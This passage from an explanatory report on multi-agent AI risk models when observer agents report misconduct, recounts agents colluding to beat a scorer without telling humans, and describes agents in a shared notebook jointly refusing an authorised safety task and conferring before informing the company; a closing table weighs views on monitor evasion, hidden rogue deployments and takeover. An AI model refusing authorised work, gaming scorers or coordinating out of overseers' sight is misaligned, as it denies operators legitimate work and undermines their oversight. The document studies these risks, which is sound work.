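With 20 observers, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0, the probability is 88%. If agents have no obvious way to report and b falls to 0.01, the probability is less than 10%. If b stays at 0.2 but there is an even chance that the observers share the fault, it is 44%, and adding observers can't raise it above 50%. The formula doesn't include the size of the whole population. Where agents do separate jobs, k may be zero. A report also helps only if somebody acts on it before the harm is done.

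Two of these conditions did not hold in the July attack. Several agents recognised that the attack was wrong, but none told a human, and nearly all the others on the board wanted to beat the scorer. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never saw the board, so their good behaviour did not protect against the attack.

Anthropic's risk report describes a case in which researchers asked several agents with a shared notebook to look for training data that could cause misalignment without human reviewers noticing. One agent wrote in the notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others followed it in refusing the task. 凤凰网 reports that a human supervisor discovered this only after three days, when the work was running late. An objector with this much influence could stop an attack, as people who rely on a well-behaved majority expect, but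 this one stopped legitimate safety work. Anthropic had authorised the task, so the agents were acting against their operator's wishes, and they told one another before anyone told the company. Anthropic called the episode worrying.

The majority does better when it has clear instructions and a way to act. In the simulated social network, ordinary users who warned each other cut fraud sharply, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted a spreading instruction and warned its partner. An operator could raise b by giving agents a reporting channel that people monitor, and lower c by having different models observe each other. Neither measure would help much against harm that one instance can do in a single step.

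### What would change each view

Everyone involved accepts that the July agents caused real harm. They disagree about whether monitors would detect a more careful group, whether instances that fail together would also cooperate, and whether those instances' aims would grow. Different observations should weaken each position.

| View | Observation that should weaken it |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic: hidden misalignment is unlikely to escape notice | Models repeatedly evade realistic monitoring in tests, or staff find long-running sabotage by accident |
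| OpenAI: layered defences can contain the risk | One cause defeats several layers, or agents finish doing serious harm before staff order a halt |
| Anderson: one trigger could turn many instances, and swarms grow more ambitious | Shared triggers misalign few instances in varied tests, and ambitious aims spread poorly even when recruiters try equally hard |
| Cotra: a hidden group could lead to takeover | More capable agents pass up realistic chances to set up a hidden group, or staff reliably find and remove the groups they set up |
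| Newport: the agents' apparent plans are mostly an artefact | Changing what agents believe about the scorer changes their conduct as a goal-based account predicts, whatever they write |
| A well-behaved majority would stop a minority | Agents with an easy way to report serious misconduct by others stay silent |

If no company found a rogue deployment for a year, that would not settle the dispute between Anthropic and Cotra, because there might be none or they might be well hidden. A company could learn more by having a separate team plant harmless test deployments in its systems and recording how many the security staff find, how quickly they find them, and whether they can remove every copy.
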